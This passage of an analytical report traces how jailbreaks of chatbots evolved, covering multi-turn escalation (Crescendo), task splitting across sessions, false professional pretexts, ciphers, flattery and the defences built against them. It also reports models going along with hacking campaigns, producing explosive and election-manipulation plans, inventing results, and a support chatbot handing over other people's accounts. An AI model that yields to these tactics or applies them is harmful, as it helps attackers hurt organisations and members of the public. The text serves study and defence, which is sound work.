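An experiment on Llama 2 70B, a Meta model whose output probabilities can be inspected, supports this. The researchers used a three-message conversation that ended with a request for a paragraph containing a swear word. The estimated chance of compliance with the last message was 99.9% with the whole conversation in place and 17.3% without the first message. When they restored the model's preceding answer sentence by sentence, compliance generally became more likely with each addition, except where a sentence mentioned that the word was controversial. Removing the most influential sentence did not stop the effect, so it came from the accumulated context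 rather than a single phrase. The experiment tested only one example, about swearing, on one model, and the researchers inferred compliance from the first word of the reply.

They also tried Crescendo by hand on seven models: GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Gemini Ultra, Claude 2, Claude 3, Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B. The ten tasks covered subjects such as weapons, drugs, hate speech, misinformation and sex. With up to four attempts at each task, they succeeded in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task. Two of the 69 count as successes because the model wrote the answer, although Gemini's service then blocked it.

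For a larger test, they built Crescendomation, a program in which GPT-4 writes the attacker's messages and adjusts them to the target's replies. They ran it ten times on each of 50 requests from AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests, with up to ten rounds of conversation per run.

| Measure | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average success rate per run | 56.2% | 82.6% |
| Requests answered in at least one of ten runs | 98% | 100% |
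| Average success rate of the next-best method | 40.0% | 42.4% |

According to the paper's summary, Crescendomation performed 29–61% better than other methods on GPT-4 and 49–71% better on Gemini Pro. These figures match the gap in success rates divided by Crescendomation's own rate rather than the rival method's. In percentage points, the lead was still large, at 16 to 34 on GPT-4 and 40 to 59 on Gemini Pro.

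GPT-4 also graded the answers and checked those grades in a second round, and the researchers reviewed the highest-scoring answers. They acknowledge that the automatic grading produced both false positives and false negatives. Difficulty varied widely by subject. SC Media noted that the automated version had a 100% success rate on four models for election misinformation and for rants full of swearing, but explicit sexual content was hard to obtain from almost all of them.

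Escalation was not always necessary either. In a separate test of 15 tasks on five models, the program's quickest success took one message in 13 of the 75 task-model combinations, most of which involved misinformation. Harder tasks took more turns, usually fewer than five and at most ten.

### Why a filter that judges one message at a time misses it

A filter might score each message separately for harm and block any that scores above a threshold. A persona prompt or a settings-file template has to put everything into one message, so its score may well exceed the threshold. Someone using escalation can keep every message's score below the threshold while the conversation as a whole moves towards the forbidden answer. Lowering the threshold would help little, because it would also block people with an honest interest in the same subject. The last message may simply ask the chatbot to continue,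 which is harmless after a discussion of gardening but could be a request for harmful details after ten minutes of discussing a murder.

When Microsoft tried to defend its own products against multi-turn jailbreaks, its existing filter could not detect an intention to jailbreak, because no single message was a threat and looking for keywords was not enough. The chatbot could not detect it either, because each request went only slightly beyond something it had already written.

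Microsoft's main fix was to score all the messages in a conversation together instead of only the latest one, in effect replacing *s*(*m*ₙ) with *s*(*m*₁, …, *m*ₙ). The company reports, without giving figures, that this change alone made Crescendo significantly less effective against its existing detectors. If the claim is right, the detectors could already recognise the pattern but had not received enough of the conversation to do so. Microsoft also updated its Copilot assistants and introduced an "AI Watchdog", a separate model trained on examples of attacks. The user's instructions to the chatbot should not affect this model.

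Filters on the chatbot's answers can also stop an attack, as Gemini's did twice in the manual tests. They are less useful against misinformation, because a false article about an election can resemble an ordinary one.

Safety measures inside the model had a similar gap. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) tested circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. The multi-turn attack Crescendo got past them, although earlier work had found that they cut the average success rate of unfamiliar single-message attacks to 3.8%. The researchers ran 20 automated attacks for each of ten forbidden aims, then carried out five by hand because they didn't fully trust the automatic scoring.

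Human testers had similar success. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) collected 537 successful conversations containing 2,912 prompts, an average of 5.4 each, and found that defences which held up well against automated single-message attacks failed against these. Because the conversations differed from the automated attacks in both using human testers and spanning several messages, this comparison cannot separate the two effects. *MultiBreak* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of conversation by using the same harmful aims for single-message and multi-turn attacks. It found that the multi-turn versions succeeded more often on the first attempt, although its single-message prompts all came from one automated method. Together with the circuit-breaker results, this makes it likely that conversation itself contributed to the failures, and not just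 the ingenuity of human testers.

### Three dates for each family

Users may rely on a method long before anyone names it, and providers may act before or after the name appears.

| Family | Earliest trace among users | Naming by researchers or a company | First provider response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-like formats | 13 May 2024, Pliny's template for GPT-4o; earlier use is likely | 24 April 2025, "Policy Puppetry" | About 29 May 2024, when OpenAI removed Godmode; no response to Policy Puppetry found |
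| Multi-turn escalation | Not found | April 2024, "Crescendo" | By 11 April 2024, when Microsoft announced its updates; exact date not found |

The first row depends on counting Pliny's form-like prompt as an early policy-like format. The prompt has the same labelled fields and rules for output, but it isn't presented as a policy. Under a stricter definition, the row would also lack an earliest trace among users, because HiddenLayer developed its version in-house. OpenAI's patch of the GPT-4o prompt is undated and may have come before it removed Godmode. OpenAI took both steps in response to Pliny's particular prompts, and SecurityWeek's report on Policy Puppetry quotes no reply from any provider.

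The first use of escalation is hard to date because the technique is hard to recognise. Users were persuading chatbots over several messages within days of ChatGPT's release, as shown by Willison's game of December 2022, in which the player tried to talk ChatGPT round after a refusal. Crescendo differs from that game because it works up to the forbidden request instead of starting with it. Microsoft wrote that it had "discovered" the technique, but this can only be true of the systematic study of it. Russinovich and colleagues cite earlier research on attacks using several exchanges, including 2023 work by Haoran Li and colleagues that inserted invented dialogue into a chatbot's history.

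Russinovich and colleagues reported Crescendo to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and Microsoft itself, then waited three months before publishing, so the first reports probably went out around the start of 2024. None of the companies complained or asked for more time. One, which the paper doesn't name, worked with the researchers to improve its filters. Only Microsoft's changes have a public date.

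### Pasting a template and steering a conversation

Most of the effort in using a template goes into writing it. Once Pliny or HiddenLayer has found a layout that works, anyone can paste it and insert a new request. Sestito called this a "point-and-shoot approach" that an attacker could use without knowing which model was behind a service. That description slightly overstates the ease, given the adjustments that SecurityWeek mentions and the retries that Pliny recommended, but adjusting a template is still far less work than writing a new one.

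Each user of escalation has to write their own conversation, because the messages must respond to what the chatbot has just written. After a refusal, the user has to reword the last message or start over. When Russinovich and colleagues replayed conversations that had worked on one model against another, some still succeeded. Election misinformation got through at least 90% of the time, but success on the hardest tasks fell almost to zero. These figures are a lower limit, because the researchers did not change the messages, some of which referred to answers that the second model had never given. The general method transfers best, and it is simple enough for a person to explain in a sentence and for a program to apply. Microsoft released one such program, Crescendomation, as part of PyRIT, its free toolkit for testing AI systems. This gave escalation some of the convenience of a template,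 at least for people able to run the software.

Skill at steering a chatbot is also hard to write down, whereas people without that skill can copy a DAN prompt. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who were manipulating language models in December 2022 and January 2023. After the first interview, they made sure to ask for live demonstrations, partly to uncover knowledge that the participants used but could not state.

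Kumari reports that a framework from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, scores how easily someone can use a jailbreak separately from how easily others can find and reproduce it. A published template would score high on both. Multi-turn escalation is easy to discover, since people persuade one another in much the same way, but using it on a difficult request takes patience.

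Pasted templates are easier for researchers to count than multi-turn jailbreaks. People who paste a template leave near-identical copies on forums and in chat logs, which Shen and colleagues' method of grouping prompts by wording would easily find. But two people who gradually steer a chatbot to the same forbidden answer may not share a sentence. A collection of jailbreak prompts would probably also leave out a forum post that says "ask about the history first, then work up to it", because it contains advice but no prompt.

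Escalation is hard to find in chat logs. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *JailbreakHunter* that a conversation can run to more than ten rounds, occasionally more than a hundred, and that the meaning of each message depends on the replies before it. Their software can compare single messages with 666 previously published jailbreak prompts, which suits templates because a new one often resembles an old one. To study escalation, an analyst uses the software to find a conversation in which the chatbot produced harmful content and trace how it got there, then has to decide whether the user planned the route or drifted into it. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) drew on more than two million real conversations, too many for people to read in this way.

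Jin and colleagues also warn that users keep some successful jailbreaks private and discuss them more covertly than before. This secrecy hides templates as well as escalation, but a template has to circulate to be useful to many people, and each copy gives researchers another chance to find it. Public collections therefore probably understate escalation more than they understate templates, though nobody has measured the difference.

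The main records of 2023, Shen and colleagues' collection and the archived votes from Jailbreak Chat, both stop in December of that year, so they don't cover this period. Hart wrote in *Hackers are learning to exploit chatbot 'personalities'* (May 2026) that newer attacks "look less like commands and more like conversations". He may be right, but this is a reporter's impression rather than a count. Journalists would also have heard more about conversational attacks after April 2024 simply because Microsoft had named one.

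## Reasoning models and mixed techniques, 2025 to 2026

While users were learning to spread a forbidden request over a conversation, providers were introducing reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, often called a chain of thought, before they reply. Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, has a setting that controls how much of this "thinking" it does. Reasoning gave models a better chance of recognising a disguised request, but attackers could also try to influence the reasoning itself.

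### How reasoning changes a refusal

A model that answers immediately has to begin complying or refusing with its first words. Many older jailbreaks exploited this by forbidding the usual openings of a refusal. A reasoning model can work out what a request is for before answering. Suppose a reader asks the library's chatbot for a bedtime story in which a detective reads the last chapter aloud. The model can note in its reasoning that the story would give away the ending, recall the library's rule and decline. Developers can train models to check requests against a written policy in this way, and OpenAI calls its version deliberative alignment.

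But the model also generates its reasoning from the conversation, so the user's words affect the reasoning too. If *x* is the conversation, *r* a possible chain of reasoning and *y* an answer, the chance of that answer is

P(*y* | *x*) = Σᵣ P(*r* | *x*) · P(*y* | *x*, *r*)

The formula multiplies the chance that the model writes a given chain of reasoning by the chance that the chain leads to the answer, then adds up the results for all possible chains. Safety training can make a forbidden answer very unlikely once the reasoning has identified the request as forbidden, but an attacker can still try to make that reasoning less likely. For instance, a reader might falsely claim to be the novel's editor, and the model might believe the claim, correctly conclude that the rule doesn't apply to editors, and reveal the murderer.

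Ye and colleagues' attack, described in the previous section, used the more direct method of forging the reasoning. 虎嗅网's *你忽悠AI 的样子，颇有你老板忽悠你时的风采* (2026), a Chinese article on recent jailbreaks, describes another method, in which researchers used open-ended questions to lead models into justifying dangerous requests for themselves. The article reports that this worked on models including Gemini and succeeded 84% of the time on average, though such an average can hide large differences between models. It also reports that models' defences were triggered more easily when a person argued the case for them.

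The same article describes a simpler experiment, in which researchers from a university in Rome and a laboratory called DEXAI rewrote 1,200 dangerous requests as verse. The success rate rose sharply, although only the style had changed. This looks like mismatched generalisation, since safety training consists mostly of plainly worded requests. It also suggests that models can still misjudge a request because of its literary form, as they could in 2022.

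Providers usually hide some or all of a model's reasoning. In 2026 Willison highlighted a paper in which researchers recovered hidden reasoning from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models by jailbreaking weaker models from the same companies. An attacker who can read the reasoning behind a refusal can see what led to it and may be able to write a better second attempt.

These are all research results. Anthropic's detailed account of a real hacking campaign, discussed below, mentions neither forged reasoning nor verse. The hackers relied on a false story about who they were.

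### Twenty-eight jailbreaks from experts

Reasoning also helps a model follow complicated instructions, including the instructions in a jailbreak. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, studied this effect at Anthropic. They assembled 28 jailbreaks, including 15 from the company's bug bounty, a programme that rewards outsiders for finding weaknesses. Government testing teams in Britain and the United States supplied five more. Of the other eight, seven came from published research and one was a "Godmode" template by Pliny.

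Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks used ciphers to disguise the question, the answer or both. The rest used methods such as role-play, forged instructions and machine-generated strings. By the paper's labels, 17 of the 28 combined at least two mechanisms. One combined a cipher with a persona prompt like those of 2022, in which the model plays a DAN-style assistant with no morals.

The researchers wanted to know how much a jailbreak damages the answers it obtains. A model that has to decode a question, stay in character and reply in another code may make mistakes that it would otherwise avoid. Earlier researchers had named this loss the "jailbreak tax". Zhu and colleagues measured it with harmless multiple-choice questions, mainly on biology, from five standard tests. If *A*₀ is a model's accuracy without a jailbreak and *A*ⱼ its accuracy with one, the relative loss is

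(*A*₀ − *A*ⱼ) / *A*₀

A model that normally answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly, but only 60 when jailbroken, has lost 25% of its accuracy. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best score, because a determined attacker would also look for the most effective way to ask.

Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five models, lost 33.1% on average. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when set to its maximum thinking effort. Among Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, the more capable models generally lost less. On every test, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking did better than Sonnet 4.5 did with no jailbreak.

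Much of the difference came from the ciphers. Opus 4.5 could decode several that Haiku 4.5 could not, whereas jailbreaks based on role-play or forged instructions barely reduced the performance of any model from Sonnet 4 upwards. Wei and colleagues had seen the same advantage in GPT-4 in 2023. A more capable model also has more ability left to answer the question after decoding it.

The loss was larger on work that needed more reasoning, averaging 21.8% across all the models on the test that depended most on reasoning and 12.0% on the one that depended least. The researchers treat the pattern as suggestive because they had only five tests, which also differed in other ways. In a preliminary trial on a longer task that involved taking actions, some of the jailbreaks cut performance by 40% on average, even on a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful. The claim in the paper's title therefore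 holds better for answering questions than for carrying out a project.

A jailbreak that preserves a model's ability still has to get past the provider's filters, and most of the 28 jailbreaks do not defeat Anthropic's current classifiers. The researchers tested this with 25 harmful biology requests on the three models that had those classifiers: Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

| Jailbreak | Exchanges the classifier let through | Ability lost |
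|---|---:|---:|
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking | 92–100% | Under 5% |
| A request posing as part of an official exercise | 84% on two of the three models | 10–14% |
| Complex ciphers | 52–92% | About a third |
| Most of the others | Close to 0% | Varied |

For these percentages, the researchers counted every exchange that the classifier did not block. A classifier has no reason to block a refusal or a useless answer, so the percentages are not attack success rates.

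Boundary Point Jailbreaking, from testers at the UK AI Security Institute, uses a program to search for strings of text that mislead the classifier. The attacker puts one of these strings in front of the question. Unlike all the families in the earlier sections, this technique doesn't require a person to write a character, story or argument. The model can ignore the string and answer the question, which probably explains why it loses so little ability. Zhu and colleagues call the technique the strongest universal jailbreak against safeguards now in use and conclude that developers should not count on jailbreaks to make a model's answers worse.

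The mix of techniques in this collection is a poor guide to ordinary use. Many of the jailbreaks targeted safeguards against biological weapons, where classifiers read both the question and the answer, and a cipher can disguise both. Someone who wants a chatbot to write an obscene story usually faces weaker barriers and has little reason to use a cipher. All 28 jailbreaks are fixed templates that a program can apply, so the collection contains no conversations in which the attacker responds to the model's replies. Each jailbreak counts once, however many people used it. The paper, citing Shen and colleagues, describes persona templates as the dominant kind of jailbreak prompt circulating among ordinary users.

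### Professional pretexts in real misuse

Providers' reports on misuse contain better evidence of what real attackers do, at least in hacking. The most detailed is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

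The hackers first had to persuade Claude to take part, since its training should have led it to refuse. They claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and told Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. The story was plausible because companies do hire specialists to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. Anthropic calls this tactic role-play, but unlike in DAN, the user takes on the false identity, and the model can remain a helpful assistant that follows its rules.

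The group also split the work into narrow technical jobs, such as scanning a system or checking whether a password worked. Its own software kept the overall plan and gave each copy of Claude one job, which looked legitimate in isolation. A reader could use a similar method on the library's chatbot by asking in separate chats who is alive in the final chapter, who is in prison and who inherits the house. No single answer names the colonel's murderer, but the reader can work it out from all three.

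Task splitting resembles Crescendo, but it is harder to catch with Microsoft's main fix for Crescendo, which is to score a whole conversation together. That fix helps much less when the parts are in separate sessions and only the attacker's software connects them. More reasoning about each request may not help either, because no single request contains the information that connects the parts.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, with people approving major steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Claude sometimes invented results or claimed to have found passwords that did not work, which caused problems for the hackers. The amount of activity eventually exposed the group. Anthropic investigated for ten days, banned the accounts as it found them and afterwards improved its classifiers for cyberattacks.

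The report includes none of the group's prompts, so outsiders cannot judge how much the false identity and the division of tasks each contributed. Anthropic also described only its own service, although it thought the case probably reflected how attackers use other leading models.

In November 2025 the Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, reported that some had posed to Gemini as cybersecurity researchers or as students in a "capture-the-flag" competition, where players practise breaking into systems made vulnerable on purpose. One hacker asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system that had already been broken into, and Gemini declined to give a detailed answer on safety grounds. The hacker then presented the task as part of a contest and got useful information. Google says the same person or group kept using the pretext for several weeks, for phishing and other work.

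In this small but clear example, a real attacker learned from a refusal, making much the same request again and changing only the explanation for it. SecurityBrief reports that Google linked the attacker to China, took action to stop the activity and strengthened Gemini's defences against similar misuse.

Google's later reports hint at the same approach. The February 2026 edition of the Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers the last quarter of 2025 and, according to Particle.news' *Google Blocks Large-Scale Gemini Cloning Attempts as Report Details State-Backed Abuse*, describes APT31, a Chinese hacking group, using an expert persona while it analysed ways to attack software. Scoop's *Google Threat Report Warns AI-Driven Cyber Operations Are Scaling* says the May edition found "expert-style prompting" by groups associated with China and North Korea. Neither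 summary makes clear that the persona was a jailbreak. People often tell a chatbot to act as an expert in the hope of better answers, and Scoop says the hackers wanted better attack code.

Another case looks more like the jailbreaks of 2023. Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* reports research by the Israeli company Gambit Security on an unknown hacker who told Claude, in Spanish, to act as an elite hacker. Claude at first warned that the user's intentions seemed malicious, but eventually complied and ran thousands of commands on government networks. Anthropic banned the accounts. A simple persona could evidently still be part of a successful attack, although the hacker's persistence after the first warnings may have mattered more.

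Security work makes a good pretext because attackers and defenders ask many of the same questions. A chatbot normally cannot check whether a user works for a security firm or has permission to test a system. If it refused everyone who might be lying, it would be of little use to the people who fix software.

In June 2026 this problem became a political dispute. Masnick, Moody and colleagues (2026) reported on the technology site Techdirt that Anthropic had shut off access to its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after the US government imposed export controls on them. The trigger was a jailbreak that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had reported to the government. But Willison quotes the security specialist Katie Moussouris as confirming that the supposed jailbreak was a request to fix some code. If so, it needed neither a false identity nor a special format. Whether it counts as a jailbreak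 then depends on whether Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to stop it from repairing that code, since fixing a flaw and exploiting it both involve finding it.

Providers' reports show that real attackers used professional pretexts and split tasks into parts. But providers publish cases that are serious or new, and their threat teams look for organised hackers, so the reports do not show how common either technique was among people who jailbreak chatbots for fiction, curiosity or fun.

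### Flattery, doubt and persistence

In May 2026 Hart reported in The Verge that attackers were turning to conversation and exploiting the personalities that companies give their chatbots. One of the main examples came from Mindgard, a company that sells AI security testing. Its *Claude eagerly offers instructions to make explosives used in terrorist attacks* describes a conversation of about 25 turns with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tester praised and deferred to Claude while also making false statements that cast doubt on its beliefs about its own abilities. By the end, Claude had produced instructions for making an explosive.

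The case is unusually informative because Claude's reasoning was visible. In it, Claude accepted the tester's false statements as evidence, treated the exchange as legitimate research and expressed growing uncertainty about what it could do. Reasoning gave the model a chance to notice the manipulation, but Claude mostly built on it. Displayed reasoning is an incomplete record of why a model does something, so this is only a clue to the cause.

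Mindgard stresses that the tester never asked for explosives or used forbidden words, but this slightly understates the tester's role. The tester chose from lists of risky topics that Claude had proposed, encouraged it to continue and asked for longer answers. Still, Claude suggested many of the next steps, whereas in Crescendo the user plans the route towards a forbidden answer. A filter looking for dangerous requests in the user's messages would have found little.

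Mindgard blames Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how the model should behave. The constitution says that Claude deserves respectful treatment, and Mindgard argues that this made the model especially responsive to flattery. This is possible, but Mindgard does not describe trying the same moves without the praise, or on a model without such a document. Its earlier work also gives some reason for doubt, because Grok, another company's chatbot, had begun to offer forbidden material unprompted after a Mindgard tester got it to reveal its system instructions. A model's tendency to follow its own recent text, which Russinovich and colleagues found in Crescendo, could explain much of the escalation in both cases.

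Mindgard found the weakness on 7 February and emailed Anthropic on 17 April. It says it received a standard reply about appealing against a banned account. Mindgard asked Anthropic to pass the report to the right team, announced on 22 April that it would publish, and published on 5 May. Its timeline lists no further response.

Other testers reported similar results. In March 2026 CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that of ten chatbots, only Claude and Snapchat's did not give advice on planning a school shooting. Mindgard claims in *Ten of ten AI chatbots give school shooting planning advice* that its testers later obtained such advice from both. A chatbot that passes a test of fairly direct questions can evidently fail when a skilled person manipulates it, although one success does not show how often this would happen.

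Kevin Zwaan, a Dutch hacker, used argument more than flattery. Techzine's *ChatGPT easily bypasses its own guardrails; all LLMs are inherently unsafe* reports his claim to have jailbroken two OpenAI models, GPT 5.3 and 5.4 mini, by discussing how their rules limited them. He had earlier got Claude to write malicious software within eight hours by flooding it with arguments that safety rules were bad. Hours of such arguments make a reply that agrees with them more likely, so his results don't depend on his belief that language models naturally want to be free.

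*Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), published on 21 October 2026, describes how journalists at the news site Transformer jailbroke Claude Opus 4.6 in a long exchange. The model produced an 11-page plan to discourage Americans from voting, with 135 fake personas on TikTok and 3,000 more accounts to post comments. Anthropic had released Fable 5, with additional safeguards, four months earlier, so the test does not show how Anthropic's most closely guarded model would have responded.

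All these attacks depended on one person's skill and on conversations that others cannot easily repeat. Researchers at the Wharton business school tested persuasion more systematically, holding 126,000 "conversations" with GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They concluded that basic persuasion techniques could get past the models' protections, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards*. The team included Robert Cialdini, a psychologist known for his work on persuasion. All three models are small and inexpensive, and the result may not carry over to the largest models.

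The clearest case involving real attackers concerned account recovery. Around the start of June 2026, hackers talked Meta's customer support chatbot into giving them control of other people's accounts (Schneier, 2026, *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*). The chatbot wrongly took an action, whereas most earlier jailbreaks had produced only text. Instagram, which Meta owns, said it had fixed the problem, but it is unclear how many users lost access. Schneier thought the company had probably blocked that particular tactic, but that many others remained and nobody could block them as a class.

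## The view that model hardening drove the shifts

Schneier's point about Meta's chatbot, that blocking one tactic leaves others open, also fits the hardening view of jailbreaking's history. On this view, one kind of jailbreak dominates until providers learn to stop it, and users then switch to another that the latest defence does not cover.

Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, write that better safeguards force skilled attackers to develop increasingly complex jailbreaks. When Anthropic announced a new generation of classifiers, it similarly said that jailbreaks had evolved to exploit previously unidentified weaknesses. Shen and colleagues apply this view more cautiously to DAN. Sestito describes the same process when he complains that safety training suppresses one trick only for another to appear. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the idea that its defences determine what attackers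 do, but its staff also see attacks that outsiders don't.

### How each family fits a gap in the defences

The first argument for hardening is that each kind of jailbreak suited the defences of its time. DAN and Developer Mode were long texts that people copied, so a provider could train a model to recognise them. A request framed as a bedtime story is harder to recognise because it has no standard wording and need not mention rules. Forging official-looking settings became useful once developers trained models to obey some sources over others. Escalation got past filters that scored one message at a time, and hackers who split a job between sessions could get past filters that scored a whole conversation. Ciphers help when a classifier reads the model's answer, because they disguise its content.

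Such a pattern is easy to find in hindsight, because any jailbreak that still works must exploit something the defences miss. The kinds of jailbreak also didn't appear in a neat order, since users were already writing fiction to get around refusals before DAN. A fairer test is to run the same jailbreaks against successive versions of one model, which Shen and colleagues did in 2023.

### The safeguard of November 2023

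OpenAI offered developers dated versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT. Shen and colleagues ran the 55 prompts from their large clusters against the versions of 1 March, 13 June and 6 November 2023. They also tried 129 prompts from the smaller clusters. The table gives the share of forbidden questions that each version answered.

| Version | No jailbreak | Large clusters, average | Large clusters, best prompt | Smaller clusters, average | Smaller clusters, best prompt |
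|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| 13 June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| 6 November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

The prompts' success rates barely changed between March and June. If OpenAI patched the ChatGPT website in those months, the patches either didn't block these prompts or weren't applied to the developer versions. In November, 39 of the 55 prompts (about 71%) had a success rate below 10%, including those that had worked best before.

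The first column shows that the model still answered about 42% of the questions when the researchers asked them without a jailbreak, so it had not become stricter about the questions themselves. Adding a typical jailbreak now made an answer much less likely. The researchers then put harmless questions, such as the sum 1 + 1, inside prompts that had stopped working, and the model refused those too. They concluded that OpenAI had probably added an unannounced safeguard that reacted to the jailbreak text, whatever the question inside it.

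They next tested whether the safeguard depended on the exact wording. They translated prompts into Chinese and back, had a language model reword them, or added random typing errors. Changing 1%, 5% and 10% of the words in the most effective prompts raised the best success rate from 47.7% to 51.7%, 77.8% and 85.7%. Translation raised it to 60.0%, and the two methods of rewording to 68.7% and 71.4%. On average, the researchers needed fewer than ten attempts to produce a version that did better than the original.

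These results show the weakness of a defence that recognises known text. Suppose the library keeps a copy of every Professor Spoiler prompt and blocks any message that resembles one. A reader who pastes the prompt will be refused even when asking about opening hours, while another who makes the same request but changes enough of the prompt's words will get through. Because the defence works against copying, it should favour jailbreaks that people write themselves, such as an original story or a long conversation. But users can also edit the old prompt, which takes less effort than learning a new method. This kind of hardening therefore explains the many versions of DAN better than it explains a move from DAN to another family.

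The best results also make the safeguard look weaker than it was against most prompts. Averaged over all the prompts, the most successful kind of change raised the success rate from 10.3% to 38.8%, still far below March's 68.5%. About half of the safeguard's effect therefore survived, unless the changes themselves made some prompts less effective. A detector can learn features that many jailbreaks share, which is how the one built by Piet and colleagues caught most wrappers absent from its training data.

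Three prompts from the smaller clusters, two from Discord and one from FlowGPT, still worked more than 80% of the time in November. A provider can only train against prompts it knows about, and it may have overlooked these because few people had copied them. Whether the safeguard explains DAN's decline also depends on when it arrived.

### Ranking instructions and applying policies

Later defences tried to target what a jailbreak does instead of how it is worded. In 2024 OpenAI introduced the instruction hierarchy, a method that trains a model to rank instructions by their source. System instructions outrank the user's messages, which outrank text from web pages or software tools. For example, if a library chatbot's system instructions forbid giving away the endings of books, a settings file from a reader that allows it should have no effect.

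The hierarchy should mainly weaken policy-like formats and prompts such as Developer Mode, in which the user claims authority they do not have. It should do less against a sentimental story or a gradual escalation, because neither requires the user to challenge the provider's authority. HiddenLayer's success with Policy Puppetry in April 2025 suggests that the hierarchy was still unreliable a year later. Ye and colleagues found that models judge a passage's source by its style, which may explain why.

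OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model family released that July, reports a test of how well models resisted hostile instructions placed in the results of searches and other software functions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect score, GPT-5.1 scored 0.423, GPT-5.4 scored 0.697 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, scored 0.910. These attacks are prompt injections rather than jailbreaks, but resisting either takes the same judgement about whose instructions to follow.

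In August OpenAI added results from GPT-Red, a model it had trained to invent attacks. These tests are closer to jailbreaking because they include users who try to override the system instructions directly. But the attacker can write only one message each time, so the tests don't cover escalation over several messages.

In December 2024 OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which trains reasoning models to check requests against a written policy. This training should mainly weaken jailbreaks that use fiction, poetry or simple ciphers, and those that dictate the opening words of the reply, whose success Wei and colleagues attributed to competing objectives. It should be less effective against a convincing false identity.

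The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, lists deliberative alignment among the measures behind recent progress in safeguards. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* also credits real-time monitoring and faster fixes for newly found jailbreaks. Companies introduced these measures together, so the report cannot show how much each contributed.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 without its outer filters against difficult multi-turn jailbreaks, in which the attacker adapts and escalates. Judged by its worst results, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. The results suggest that training alone brought no clear gain against escalation between these two models, though OpenAI calls them directional because it is still changing the test.

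AISI found that models' resistance to jailbreaks was almost unrelated to their capability. It compared models' resistance to attacks from a public competition with their scores on a standard test of scientific knowledge, which accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance (*R*² = 0.097). AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort companies put into them. This supports the hardening view, because better resistance seems to require deliberate work rather than arising because more capable models detect tricks more easily.

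### Classifiers that read the conversation

Filters did little to stop the jailbreaks of 2023. When Shen and colleagues added OpenAI's moderation filter to the March version of GPT-3.5, it cut the average success rate by only 9.1 percentage points. Two filters from other developers cut it by 3.0 and 1.9 points. OpenAI's filter cut the success rate of the most effective prompts by 43.1 points, but users had many other prompts.

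In January 2025, Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers, which follow a written set of rules about what to allow and block. A classifier that reads the chatbot's answer can ignore how the request was framed. If the answer contains forbidden information, it makes no difference whether the user got it with a DAN persona, a role-play about a dead grandfather or a prompt formatted as a settings file. Such a classifier should weaken all the older families of jailbreak at once, within the subjects it covers. It is more likely to miss an answer written in cipher or split into harmless-looking pieces. Most of the expert jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues collected used ciphers, as one would expect if attackers were adapting to classifiers.

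*Constitutional Classifiers++*, published a year later, describes a two-stage successor. According to Anthropic, a probe first checks the model's internal activity during every conversation, which takes very little compute. If the probe finds something suspicious, a more powerful classifier reads both the user's messages and Claude's replies. The previous system judged replies without seeing the user's messages, which made it harder to notice when a reply contained half of a forbidden answer and the question supplied the rest.

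*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a test in which the new system ran in the background on real traffic without blocking anything. It flagged 0.05% of the traffic, compared with 0.38% reported for the first system. A filter that interrupts fewer people is easier for a provider to apply to everyone. The new system also needed less than one-fortieth of the extra computation required by an earlier design in the same paper.

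In the second test, people spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break the system. Nobody found a universal jailbreak that consistently drew highly detailed answers to all the target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But an attacker who wanted an answer to only one of those questions could succeed without a universal jailbreak.

A month later, on 17 February 2026, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated method that Zhu and colleagues then found so effective against Anthropic's classifier. The earlier result could still be accurate, because a program can try far more variations than people can in 1,700 hours. The sequence fits the hardening view closely, since a defence stopped the prompts people could write by hand and attackers then turned to text found by a program.

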